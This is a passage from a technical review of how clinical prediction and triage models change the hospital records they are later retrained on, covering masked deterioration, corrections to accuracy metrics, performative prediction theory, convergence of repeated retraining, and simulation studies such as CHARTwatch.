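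The refitted model then predicts 0% survival, the hospital continues to withhold ECMO, and nobody survives. The refitted model is calibrated both on its training data and after launch, as the theorem allows, because its launch changes no decisions. The first launch caused the harm, and an analyst cannot detect it by comparing the refitted model with its own training data. The analyst would have to use records from before 2020 or find a hospital that still offers these patients ECMO.

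Doctors' judgment can have the same effect on records without any model. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 patients who were comatose after resuscitation at one American centre. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or died from organ failure or another arrest when treatment might also have been limited, so their outcome with full treatment was uncertain. Thirty-eight experts estimated these patients' chances of recovery had life support continued. At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 913 cases, and every expert who reviewed the case did so in 227.

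These estimates are opinions, and the experts knew that the patients had died. Most estimates were also very low, and in 988 cases all the experts put the chance of recovery below 5%. Still, a model trained on these records would count all 1,431 deaths as the natural result of the patient's condition, and some probably were not.

### Correcting for the deteriorations a model prevents

If masked deterioration makes a helpful model look inaccurate, an analyst could try to estimate how much was masked and add it back. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) proposes formulas for doing this.

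Researchers first measured the size of the problem using a published model of deterioration on hospital wards, which had an AUROC of 0.86. For each flagged patient who had not received an intervention, they simulated one with a set probability. If a patient who received a simulated intervention had deteriorated, they changed the label to "no deterioration" with a second probability, which represented how well the intervention works. As both probabilities approached 1, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, even though the model's scores did not change. A value below 0.5 means that flagged patients now deteriorate less often than others.

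Their correction aims to recover the accuracy the model would have shown if nobody had acted on it. Let D stand for deterioration and A for a flag, and let CE be the model's causal effect on the overall deterioration rate, which is negative if the model prevents deteriorations. Then

- positive predictive value = P(D | A) − CE / P(A)
- sensitivity = 1 − P(D | not A) × P(not A) / (P(D) − CE)

Here P(D | A) is the deterioration rate observed among flagged patients and P(A) is the share of patients flagged. P(D) − CE is the overall rate that would have occurred without the model. If the model affects only flagged patients, the rate among the others is the same with or without it, so the analyst can subtract their deteriorations from the total. The remainder is the number of flagged patients who would have deteriorated without the model.

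For example, suppose a flag summons an extra nurse, so nobody else waits longer. As in the running example, 24 of the 200 flagged patients deteriorate instead of 60, but the number among the other 800 stays at 40. The observed rate is 6.4%, and CE is −3.6 percentage points. Uncorrected, the positive predictive value is 12% and the sensitivity is 38%. The correction gives the right values for both, with a positive predictive value of 12% + 3.6% / 20% = 30% and a sensitivity of 1 − 4% / 10% = 60%.

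Estimating CE is the difficult part because nobody observes the rate without the model. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the treatment that the flag is supposed to prompt. They multiply the treatment's effect on treated patients by the share of patients treated, both before and after launch, and subtract the "before" figure from the "after" figure. If treatment lowers risk by 20 percentage points and the share treated rises from 10% to 28%, CE is −5.6 − (−2.0) = −3.6 percentage points.

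To test the formulas, they simulated a million patients and 100 clinicians who differed in how much they relied on the flags. Some causes of deterioration were visible to both the model and the clinician, some only to the clinician, and some to neither. They ran the simulation 100 times, giving the flag more and more influence over treatment, in four scenarios:

- The hospital introduces a new treatment together with the model.
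- The model increases the use of an existing treatment.
- The model also causes some patients to lose a treatment they would otherwise have had.
- Something else, such as a new blood test, changes treatment at the same time.

The model's true accuracy stayed constant. When the share of patients treated had risen by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the positive predictive value by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the truth in all four scenarios. (In the running example, the uncorrected figures are too low by 50% and 60%.)

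Confounding may bias a hospital's estimate of the treatment's effect. If the bias is the same before and after launch, the positive predictive value will be off by the bias times the rise in the share treated, divided by the share flagged. In the example with the extra nurse, misjudging the effect by 5 points would shift the positive predictive value by 5 × 18% / 20% = 4.5 points. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient, so it doesn't suit scores that update throughout a stay. It assumes that staff react only to flags, but a nurse who can see that one unflagged patient scored 19% and another 2% may treat them differently.

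### How the correction fails in a queue

The formulas assume that the model does not affect unflagged patients. But in a triage queue, unflagged patients wait longer, and in the running example 56 of them deteriorate instead of 40.

The correction then gives wrong results even if the analysts know CE exactly. The observed deterioration rate is 8%, and without the model it would be 10%, so CE is −2 percentage points. The corrected positive predictive value is 12% + (2% / 20%) = 22%, but the true value is 30%. The corrected sensitivity is 1 − (7% × 80%) / 10% = 44%, but the true value is 60%.

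The error comes from the 16 patients who deteriorated because they waited longer. The formulas treat all 56 deteriorations among unflagged patients as ones that would have happened anyway. Subtracting 56 from the 100 expected without the model leaves 44 for the flagged group, but the true number is 60. The formulas therefore count 16 patients as missed by the model, although they would have stayed well without it. In general, the corrected positive predictive value is too low by the number of deteriorations caused by longer waits divided by the number of flagged patients, here 16 / 200, or 8 percentage points.

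Mastrianni and colleagues note a similar omission in earlier work on AI triage in radiology, which neglected delays to patients with other urgent conditions. The correction should do little damage in quiet departments or when the added waits are short, but it is least reliable in crowded departments, where triage matters most.

Two of the simulated scenarios violated the assumption, because not being flagged made patients less likely to be treated. The corrected figures remained close to the true values in these scenarios, which suggests that the method tolerates some violation. But the simulations did not include delays caused by treating other patients first.

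If a department can see only a fixed number of patients early, the model changes who is seen early but not how many, so the confounding error described above largely cancels out. This holds only if confounding is equally strong before and after launch, which is doubtful when the model changes which patients go first.

Ansari and colleagues partly fix the problem in the scenario with a new blood test by replacing the observed rate among unflagged patients with the rate in records from before launch. In the running example that rate is 5%, and the formulas then give the correct answers, 30% and 60%. This fix adds the assumption that the underlying risk of unflagged patients hasn't changed since the old records. If an influenza outbreak raised that risk from 5% to 6%, the formulas would attribute the extra cases to the flagged group.

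### Interpreting a rise, a fall or no change

Accuracy should fall after a successful triage model is launched, but harmful delays, ordinary drift and a poor fit to the new hospital also lower it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose positive predictive value declined over time. They treat the decline as drift, but it would also appear if staff had become better at preventing the outcome.

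Similar doubts apply to Wong, Otles and colleagues' well-known 2021 evaluation of a commercial sepsis model. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% across 38,455 hospitalisations. The sensitivity and positive predictive value are close to those of the helpful model in the running example. Such results can simply come from a poor model, but van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful use of a model might also explain them. Their explanation works only to the extent that staff saw the scores and prevented the outcome by acting on them.

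A rise in accuracy after deployment deserves more suspicion than a fall. If early care helps flagged patients and waiting harms the others, both effects lower accuracy, so something else must have raised it. Staff may be withholding treatment from high-risk patients, or the early treatment may be harming them. Staff may also be testing flagged patients more often, or admitting them to intensive care as a precaution, which adds recorded outcomes without any change in health. A harmless possibility is that the new patients are easier to tell apart, for instance because more are either very ill or barely ill.

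Stable accuracy may mean that staff ignore the score, or that seeing patients earlier makes no difference. Ian Simpson, a biomedical informatics researcher, likewise says in the Science Media Centre reaction that a model whose performance doesn't change may not be effective at all. But the AUROC can also stay nearly the same when outcomes change a lot. If the department hired more doctors at launch and this halved every patient's risk, there would be 50 fewer deteriorations per 1,000 patients, while the AUROC would fall only from 0.72 to 0.71.

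Comparing outcome rates before and after launch, separately for flagged and unflagged patients, is more informative than any of the accuracy measures. In the running example, the rates suggest a benefit to flagged patients, a smaller harm to the others and a net gain. This comparison can mislead if staffing, seasons or treatments also changed, so van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomised trials for new models. They would use their table only to look for harm when a model has been launched without a trial.

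Detecting whether a model affects outcomes can require many patients. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose deliberately varying the predictions and comparing the outcomes that follow. They find that some effects remain undetectable because too few predictions are varied. A standard sample-size calculation (80% power at the 5% significance level) gives about 80 patients with the model and 80 without to detect the drop from 30% to 12% among flagged patients. Detecting the rise from 5% to 7% among everyone else takes about 2,200 of each, and more if patients who share a crowded waiting room tend to do badly together. A department could therefore confirm the benefit within weeks but need most of a year to detect the harm.

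## Working out where repeated retraining leads

When a department retrains every quarter, each model changes the records that the next one learns from. Whether the models settle down depends mainly on how strongly staff respond to the scores and on how the department turns scores into priority. Even if the models settle down, the result may not be good for patients.

### Two models that keep replacing each other

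Suppose the department in the running example flags anyone with a predicted risk of 15% or more. Model A is trained on the order-of-arrival records, so it predicts 30% for the 200 patients with the warning sign and 5% for the other 800, and flags the 200. While it is in use, the rates change to 12% and 7%. Naive retraining on records from this period gives Model B, which predicts 12% and 7% and flags nobody. Staff go back to the order of arrival, the rates return to 30% and 5%, and the next retraining gives Model A again. Deteriorations alternate between 80 and 100 a quarter, although the patients and the available treatments stay the same.

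The theory of Perdomo and colleagues has terms for this. Let θ (theta) stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. In this example they are simply the two predicted risks. D(θ) is the distribution of patients and outcomes that the hospital records while model θ is in use, so D(A) has rates of 12% and 7%, and D(B) has rates of 30% and 5%. A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. With squared error, a predicted risk of 0.30 costs (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49 if the patient deteriorates and 0.30² = 0.09 if not. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

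PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on records from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice because the model both makes the predictions and influences the records. The table gives the average squared error of each model on each set of records.

| | Records made under Model A | Records made under Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Model B | 0.073 | 0.087 |

The performative risk is 0.080 for Model A and 0.087 for Model B. But analysts who compare the two models on the latest records, which were produced while Model A was in use, find that Model B is more accurate. After they deploy Model B, its loss rises to 0.087, and Model A is more accurate on the new records.

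A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that results from its own use, so refitting on that data returns the same model. No model is stable here, because a stable model would have to predict the rates that result from its use. A model that predicts 12% for the 200 doesn't flag them, so its use doesn't produce the 12% rate it predicts.

A model is performatively optimal if its performative risk is the lowest possible. Leaving aside models that put the 800 first, the optimal one predicts 15% and 7%, with a performative risk of about 0.073. It overstates the risk of the 200 by just enough to keep flagging them. An analyst who refitted it would lower the 15% to 12% and restart the cycle.

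Stability is much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, an analyst can confirm that a model is stable by refitting it to the data produced under its own use. To confirm that it is optimal, the analyst would have to compare it with every other model on the data each would produce, which a hospital does not have.

### A threshold or a fixed number of places

The same cycle occurs at any threshold above 12% and up to 30%. At 10%, Model B would still flag the 200, so it would be stable. At 6%, Model B would flag everyone, so nobody would get priority and the cycle would return. The safe range is therefore only from just above 7% to 12%, and the analysts can't locate it until they have seen what the first model does. Levin's triage tool assigns its most urgent levels by thresholds, so a hospital that retrained such a tool naively would have to consider this problem.

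A department could instead reserve 200 priority places for the patients with the highest scores, whatever those scores are. Retraining ruins the calibration, but Model B still ranks the 200 with the warning sign first because it scores them at 12% and the others at 7%, so they keep their places. The order changes only if early care brings the rate among the 200 below 7%, which requires preventing more than 1 − 7/30, or about 77%, of their deteriorations. In the running example it prevents 60%. If it prevented 80%, the rate would be 6%, and the retrained model would give the places to patients without the sign. The 200 would wait again, and at least 60 of them would deteriorate.

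The margin is this wide only because the two groups in the example have very different risks. If some of the waiting patients had a 15% risk, early care that prevented just over half of the deteriorations among the 200 would put the wrong group first. Real models rank patients on a fine scale, so when the number of places is fixed, patients at the very top are better protected than those near the cut-off.

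### When staff respond by degrees

Staff may also respond to the score itself, for instance by checking a patient scored at 25% more often than one scored at 10%. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) worked out what naive retraining does in that case by following one kind of patient through successive periods. At first there is no score, and these patients deteriorate at their natural rate, which becomes the first score. In the next period, staff see the score and treat the patients' risk factors, giving more treatment when the score is higher. The analysts then fit a new score to the patients' characteristics before treatment and their outcomes after it.

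Let x be the risk factors on arrival, g(score, x) the risk factors after treatment, and f the probability of deterioration that results. Then

new score = f(g(old score, x)) = h(old score)

A higher old score leads to more treatment, which lowers risk factors and so reduces deteriorations. The function h is therefore decreasing. Liley and colleagues assume that every refit is perfect and uses only the latest period's records, that staff respond in the same way each time, and that each period brings new patients of the same kinds.

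The scores stop changing at a fixed point, a value z for which h(z) = z. There is exactly one such value, because h(z) falls as z rises from 0 to 1, so the difference h(z) − z falls too. Since h(z) is a probability, the difference is at least zero when z = 0 and at most zero when z = 1, so it equals zero exactly once.

The slope of h at the fixed point determines whether the scores reach it. Near the fixed point, each retraining multiplies the gap between the score and the fixed point by roughly the slope. A negative slope changes the sign of the gap, so the scores jump from one side of the fixed point to the other. With a slope of −0.8, each jump is smaller than the last, while with a slope of −1.2, each jump is larger until the limits of 0 and 1 or a flatter stretch of h stop the growth. If h is a straight line with a slope of exactly −1, the gap stays the same size.

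The scores always end up either at one value or alternating between two. Applying h twice gives an increasing function, so every second score keeps moving in one direction until it settles.

If patients have a natural risk of 30% and h(z) = 0.30 − 0.8z, every 10 percentage points of predicted risk prompt enough care to lower the actual risk by 8 points. The second column below uses h(z) = 0.30 − 1.2z, cut off at zero because a risk can't be negative.

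| Model | Score with slope −0.8 | Score with slope −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 6% | 0% |
| Third | 25% | 30% |
| Fourth | 10% | 0% |
| Fifth | 22% | 30% |
| Eventually | 16.7% | 30% and 0% in turn |

The first sequence takes 12 retrainings to come within one percentage point of 16.7%. With annual retraining, these patients would get more care one year and less the next for over a decade. The second sequence also has a fixed point, at 13.6%, but the scores move away from it unless they start exactly there.

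When the response is a straight line, the size of the slope is also the share of deteriorations prevented by acting on the first score, which is 80% in the first case and 100% in the second. Few treatments are that effective, so the score is more likely to alternate permanently where the response is steep over a narrow range of scores, such as around a threshold. In the running example, early care prevents 60% of deteriorations in the flagged group. If staff responded in proportion to the score, the slope would be −0.6 and the score would settle at about 19%.

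Mild treatment can still produce a steep response if the outcome is very sensitive to the risk factors. Liley and colleagues construct such a case for patients with a natural risk of 50%. Their formula gives successive scores of 50%, 4%, 43% and 6%, which never settle. A gentle slope at the fixed point isn't always enough for convergence. The condition that Liley and colleagues prove sufficient applies to the whole range of values the scores take.

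Real refits are imperfect, which adds another difficulty. In one simulation, a crude first score had an average error of 0.124. A logistic regression's average error was 0.056 when nobody acted on scores, but 0.197 when fitted to records from a period when staff acted on the crude score. A hospital that compared 0.124 with 0.197 might reject logistic regression, even though it is the better method.

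### The general convergence theorem

The recursion follows one group's score at a time. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues (2020) covers models with many parameters and reactions of any kind. It uses three constants:

- ε (epsilon), the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters change by 1 unit, the distribution D(θ) moves by at most ε units. For a yes-or-no outcome in one group, the distance between two distributions is the difference between the two outcome rates.
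- β (beta), the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a record or the parameters change by one unit.
- γ (gamma), the strong convexity, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A large γ means that the data determine the best parameters firmly.

If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever the starting point. After t retrainings, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the initial distance.

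Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short proof. If two models differ by a distance d, the data they bring about differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point shifts by at most βεd/γ. Retraining both models therefore multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, repeated retraining moves every starting model towards the same model.

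For one group and squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. Since ε is the size of the steepest slope of h, the theorem guarantees convergence when the slope is −0.8 but not when it is −1.2, which agrees with the recursion.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points to examples in which retraining diverges because the loss isn't smooth, the loss isn't strongly convex, or εβ/γ is above 1. It also gives a case with no stable model. A priority threshold can cause the same problem. Lowering a prediction from 15% to 14.9% changes the rate among the 200 from 12% to 30%, and no finite ε bounds such a jump.

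A neural network's loss is usually not convex in its parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a variant of the theorem whose conditions apply to the model's outputs instead. Neural networks can meet these conditions more easily.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when a record changes by one unit. Stable and optimal models are therefore nearly the same when the data barely change in response to the model, but the bound may be too loose to help when the data change a lot. In the example with slope −0.8, L is 1 and the bound is 2 × 1 × 0.8/2 = 0.8, or 80 percentage points, while the actual distance is 10 points.

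### Why a stable model may not help patients

In that example the stable score is 16.7%, and 16.7% of the patients deteriorate. The optimal score, which has the lowest performative risk, is 26.9%. It prompts more care, so only 8.5% deteriorate, and its average squared error is 0.112, compared with 0.139 for the stable score. But the optimal model predicts about three times the observed rate, while the stable model is perfectly calibrated. An analyst who judged them by calibration would therefore choose the stable model, even though about twice as many patients deteriorate under it.

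But in a queue, extra care for some patients means less for others. Liley and colleagues therefore compare scores that lead to the same total amount of treatment. In their example, half of the patients have a natural risk of 27% and the other half 73%. Naive retraining converges to scores of 23% and 63%, and 42.8% of all patients have the bad outcome. Giving all the treatment to the high-risk half lowers this to 42.3%, which is about five fewer bad outcomes per 1,000 patients with the same amount of treatment. The difference is small, but it shows that convergence doesn't lead to the best use of limited care.

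Retraining can even converge to the worst possible model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove this in *Outside the Echo Chamber* with a one-parameter example. The loss on a record z is −θz + θ²/2, so the best parameter for fixed data is θ = z. Suppose that deploying θ moves every record to z = 0.75θ. Each retraining then multiplies θ by 0.75, and the model converges to θ = 0. Substituting z = 0.75θ into the loss gives a performative risk of −0.25θ², where lower is better. The risk rises from −0.25 at θ = 1 to −0.14 after one retraining and −0.08 after two, and it converges to 0, its worst possible value. Here εβ/γ is 0.75, so the convergence theorem applies.

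The example is artificial, but it shows that convergence alone is not evidence of quality. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which people hear their own ideas confirmed without learning whether anyone outside would agree. They argue that a developer has to anticipate how the data will change in response to the model, because retraining until nothing changes leads only to stability.

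A performatively optimal model can still be bad for patients, because the usual loss functions measure prediction error, not health. Once the hospital in Balcarcel and colleagues' example withholds ECMO, every prediction of 0% survival comes true, so the refitted model has zero performative risk. The model is then both stable and optimal, even though some of these patients would have survived with ECMO.

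Stability does have practical value. Liley and colleagues note that people trust a model more if its predictions don't jump at every update. Stable predictions also make staffing easier to plan.

### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling loops

The ECMO case differs from the recursion in the direction of the effect. In a self-defeating loop, a higher predicted risk leads to a lower actual risk because staff act to prevent the outcome, whereas in a self-fulfilling loop it leads to a higher actual or recorded risk, so h increases.

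Errors tend to become visible in a self-defeating loop, whereas in a self-fulfilling loop the records match the model's mistaken predictions. If a model in a self-defeating loop underestimates a group's risk, the group gets less care, more of its patients deteriorate, and the next records show that the estimate was too low. Retraining on those records may then overcorrect the estimate.

An increasing h can also have several fixed points, so the starting point matters. Suppose that 15% of a group of transplant patients survive with ECMO and none without it, and that the hospital withholds it when predicted survival is below 10%. A model that predicts 15% is stable, because the patients get ECMO and 15% survive. But a first model might learn from only 40 such patients. Six survivors are expected, but there is about a 13% chance of three or fewer. With three, the model predicts 7.5%, the hospital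 withholds ECMO and the next model predicts 0%, which is stable too. The hospital then withholds ECMO from these patients permanently because of one small, unlucky sample, and its later data won't reveal the mistake.

Gentler self-fulfilling loops are easy to mistake for drift. Suppose that 10% of a group would need intensive care anyway and that, for every 10 points of predicted risk, doctors admit another 5% of the group as a precaution. If every admission counts as a positive label, a predicted risk of z leads to a positive rate of h(z) = 0.10 + 0.5z. With repeated retraining, the scores go from 10% to 15%, 17.5% and 18.8%, approaching 20%. An analyst who saw this rise might conclude that patients were getting sicker.

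A triage queue makes predictions about health self-defeating for both groups, but extra tests and precautionary admissions push the recorded outcomes the other way. The slope of h for a real label combines these effects, so staff may be acting on the score even when the slope is near zero.

### Learning from a limited sample

The results so far assume that the hospital has unlimited records for each retraining. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study models that learn from a limited sample when the predictions change the sample, the wider population or both. They prove upper limits on how much worse such a model can do on new people than the best available model.

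One term in these limits depends on the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to predictions. Collecting more records reduces ordinary sampling error but doesn't reduce this term unless that share falls. Repeated retraining on the changed sample makes the limit worse, and if the data react strongly enough to predictions, the term grows exponentially with the number of retrainings. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the running example, the model changes at least 52 labels per 1,000 (36 masked and 16 caused deteriorations), and a more effective triage system would change more.

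German employment records illustrate the size of the term. Job centres use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and effective training then makes the prediction wrong. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 3% (1,816) had at least one recorded characteristic change within 14 days. With 95% probability, the retrained model's logistic loss is at most 0.30 higher on new people than on its training data. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of this and the changed records for 0.29. Predicting 50% for everyone gives a logistic loss of 0.69, so 0.30 is a wide margin, but it is a worst-case limit and the true gap may be far smaller. The records contained no past predictions, so the example only illustrates the formulas.

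In the worst case, acting on the predictions makes them come true in the sample but false in the wider population. This could happen when a triage model moves from a pilot hospital to others. If staff at the pilot hospital withdraw treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, the model looks accurate there. It will look wrong at hospitals that give patients with the same score more treatment.

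Rodemann and colleagues conclude that the original model, fitted before anyone reacted to it, has the tightest guarantee, and that the later samples are most useful for estimating how strongly people react. This conclusion is incomplete for a hospital, because the guarantee covers only changes caused by people reacting to the model. Treatments and patients change too, so an original model kept for many years would drift as EuroSCORE did.

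### Assumptions that hospitals break

The basic theory assumes that people finish reacting to a new model before the next retraining. Kehrenberg and colleagues contrast drivers, who respond to a navigation app within hours, with loan applicants, who may take years to learn what a bank's model rewards. Hospital staff probably fall in between. Researchers model gradual reactions by letting the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model. Under conditions similar to those in the basic theory, repeated retraining still converges to a stable pair of a model and a data distribution.

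A slow reaction can make an unstable loop look stable. In the case with slope −1.2, if only half of the department's practice changes between retrainings, the scores run 30%, 15% and 13.5% and settle near 13.6%, instead of alternating between 30% and 0%. The fixed point is the same, but the delay has damped the jumps. If the department later trained staff to respond immediately, the alternation could begin.

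Effects can also build up over the years. In the first years, staff might treat the score as one opinion among several, giving a slope of −0.4. The scores would run 30%, 18%, 23% and 21%, and the analysts would conclude that retraining was safe. The cycle between Model A and Model B could then start once staff trusted the model enough to act automatically on a 15% threshold. The recursion also leaves out any lasting effects that care may have on returning patients, because it starts each period with the same kinds of patients.

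Another common assumption, made in much of the more practical theory, is that a person's outcome depends only on that person's own score. Analysts who know how outcomes respond to predictions can then work out the optimal prediction for each patient separately. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of schools that offer extra help to pupils who are unlikely to graduate, and they note that the assumption fails if helping one pupil leaves less help for another. It also fails in a triage queue, which is designed to ration limited staff time, so one patient's score affects how long others wait.

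Repeated retraining also needs many rounds of data. A simulation can generate these easily, but in a hospital each round means months of treating real patients under a model that isn't yet stable. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset built by deploying a series of models in the real world and recording how the data changed each time. Most experiments add an invented reaction to an existing dataset. The alternating scores in this theory therefore follow from assumptions about how staff respond, and a hospital can judge whether they apply only by measuring that response in its own department.

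## Measuring how much retraining distorts a hospital model

Nearly all estimates of the damage from naive retraining come from simulations. Researchers take real hospital records, change some labels as if staff had acted on a model's scores, and retrain the model on the altered records. The estimated loss of accuracy ranges from small to severe, and much of the variation depends on which labels the researchers change.

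### False alarms that come true

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), the earliest of these simulation studies, examined a self-fulfilling loop. A doctor who trusts a mistaken prediction of death may switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient then dies. The simulation used data from 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, with a death rate of about 10%. Only false alarms change labels in this setup, so the model never prevents a death.

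Trust is the probability that a false alarm becomes a recorded death. After each update, the analysts reset the threshold so that the model flags 20% of the survivors in their records. This share is the false positive rate, or 1 minus specificity.

A simplified calculation shows how the error grows. Suppose the model always ranks patients in the same order, and the analysts use only the latest records to set the threshold. Of 900 patients who would survive with normal care, the first model flags 180. With full trust, all 180 die, which leaves 720 recorded survivors. To flag 20% of those, the analysts lower the threshold until it catches another 144 patients. The second model therefore flags 324 of every 900 patients who would survive, or 36%. In general,

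next false positive rate = 0.2 + 0.8 × trust × current false positive rate

| Model | Full trust | Half trust |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 36% | 28% |
| Third | 49% | 31% |
| Fourth | 59% | 32% |
| Eventually | 100% | 33% |

The full simulations show a similar pattern. The false positive rate kept rising when doctors trusted the model completely, and rose much less when they were sceptical. The AUROC of a logistic regression stayed stable throughout because its ranking of the patients hardly changed.

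Adam and colleagues also let trust vary, setting it to 1 minus the model's false positive rate on the original training data, so that doctors would rely on the model less as it got worse. This slowed the rise for one type of model but not for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The random forest's threshold went up with each update, so it flagged fewer survivors in the original data and doctors trusted it more.

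The same simulations compared a model refitted every year with one fitted to data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated. The refitted model did much better without the feedback loop but worse with it. Refitting to all the records so far did less damage than refitting to the past year alone, although other researchers had recommended using only the past year when the data are free of feedback.

A follow-up by Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, examined what developers can control. Frequent updates did more harm than rare ones if the analysts discarded old records as new ones arrived, but not if they kept all the old records. A large neural network did best on clean labels, but it deteriorated faster than logistic regression when the false positive rate started at 20%, because it could fit the wrong labels more closely.

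These are worst-case results. With full trust, the first model's false alarms add 180 deaths to the 100 that would have happened anyway, and any hospital would notice that. The 2022 paper's definition of error amplification also excludes correct alarms that prevent an outcome, which are the main purpose of a triage model.

### Simulating prevented deaths

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated a model that helps patients, using 130,000 intensive care records from New York's Mount Sinai hospitals and the same Boston hospital. Their main setting is the effective intervention rate, or "prevented share" for short, which is the share of true alarms that lead staff to prevent the outcome. At 5%, staff save 5 of every 100 patients who the model correctly predicts would otherwise die, and the records show those 5 as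 false alarms. In the running example the prevented share is 60%.

To simulate staff neglecting patients with low scores, they also changed the label to death for 1% of those patients who had survived.

In the first scenario, the researchers repeatedly retrained a model that predicts death in intensive care. They divided the Boston data into ten intervals of equal length. They trained the model on one interval, changed labels in the next as if the model had been in use, and retrained it, keeping all earlier changes. After each update, they reset the threshold for 90% sensitivity.

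With a prevented share of only 5%, the model's AUROC after one retraining was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for a model that had no effect on care. Specificity was 27% instead of 44%, which means 170 more false alarms per 1,000 survivors. The losses levelled off after two or three retrainings. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as expected if they had learned from masked deterioration.

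In the journal version, published in 2023, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The preprint's headline figure, a fall from 44% to 27%, is a relative loss of 39%, at the top of that range.

In the second scenario, one model damages the training data of another. A hospital uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury, then builds a new model that predicts death. Some patients die because their kidneys fail, so preventing the injury can also prevent the death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. A prevented share of 5% for the kidney model reversed 18 of these deaths, and a share of 50% reversed 185. The new model's specificity fell from 63% to 58% at the 5% share and to 54% at the 50% share, a relative loss of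 8% to 15% according to the journal. Another model may therefore have altered a triage team's mortality labels even if the team has never used a mortality model.

In the third scenario, both models run at once. When staff act on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes and the other model's prediction becomes out of date. About 260 of 23,053 predictions became invalid if staff acted on 10% of true alarms, and about 12,800 did if they acted on 75%. In the journal version, the share of predictions that were both valid and correct fell by between 1% and 28%. This result depends heavily on the assumption that any action invalidates the other model's prediction, but many actions would hardly change it.

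### The CHARTwatch study

*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, a deterioration model used on a general internal medicine ward at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. The ward has about 4,000 admissions a year. Every hour, the model uses age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs to estimate each patient's risk of death or transfer to intensive care. If the score is high, it sends an alert to the doctors' phones. The ward has used it fully since October 2020.

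Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) compared deaths on the ward before and after CHARTwatch was launched, leaving out patients in palliative care. The death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, an adjusted relative risk of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.00). When they also allowed for changes on wards without CHARTwatch, the relative risk was 0.79 (0.50 to 1.24). The model may well save lives, but the data are also compatible with no benefit.

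The hospital then had to decide whether to retrain the model. A 2025 poster by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, describes their approach. They surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts as they happened and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34, and they tended to take more clinical action when they agreed. The researchers estimated the prevented share at about 10%, then simulated retraining at shares of 10%, 30% and 50%.

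At the share closest to CHARTwatch's own, each retraining changed the AUROC by less than 2 percentage points. But the losses add up, and five retrainings that each lowered the AUROC by the full 2 points would reduce it from 0.76 to 0.66.

The ward had too few deteriorations to measure a 2-point change directly. About 300 patients a year triggered an alert, according to Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024). Combined with the accuracy figures that Pou-Prom and colleagues report, this implies roughly 140 deteriorations a year. At that number, the 95% margin of error for an AUROC of 0.76 is about 5 points in either direction. The 2-point figure therefore also comes from a simulation, although real alerts informed one of its main settings.

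### Why the estimates differ

Vaid and colleagues found a loss of 8 points with a prevented share of 5%, while Colacci and colleagues found a loss of less than 2 points with a share of 10%. The amount of prevention can't explain this difference, because the study with more prevention had the smaller loss. In Colacci and colleagues' simulation of CHARTwatch, the model catches 70% of deteriorations and a tenth of those are prevented, so 7% of all positive labels disappear. In the intensive care simulation, the model catches 90% and 5% of those are prevented, so 4.5% disappear.

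Neglect is a more likely explanation. The Toronto simulation varied the prevented share, the sensitivity, the type of model and the frequency of retraining, but not the harm to patients who score low. This harm matters a lot when the threshold must give 90% sensitivity. The table is for 1,000 intensive care patients, 100 of whom die, and a model that flags 90 of those deaths with a specificity of 44%. It shows what happens when some labels change but the model's scores stay the same, assuming that the deaths the model misses are spread evenly among the patients who score low.

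| Change to the labels | Recorded deaths | Sensitivity at old threshold | Specificity after resetting to 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90% | 44% |
| 5% prevented share | 95.5 | 90% | 42% |
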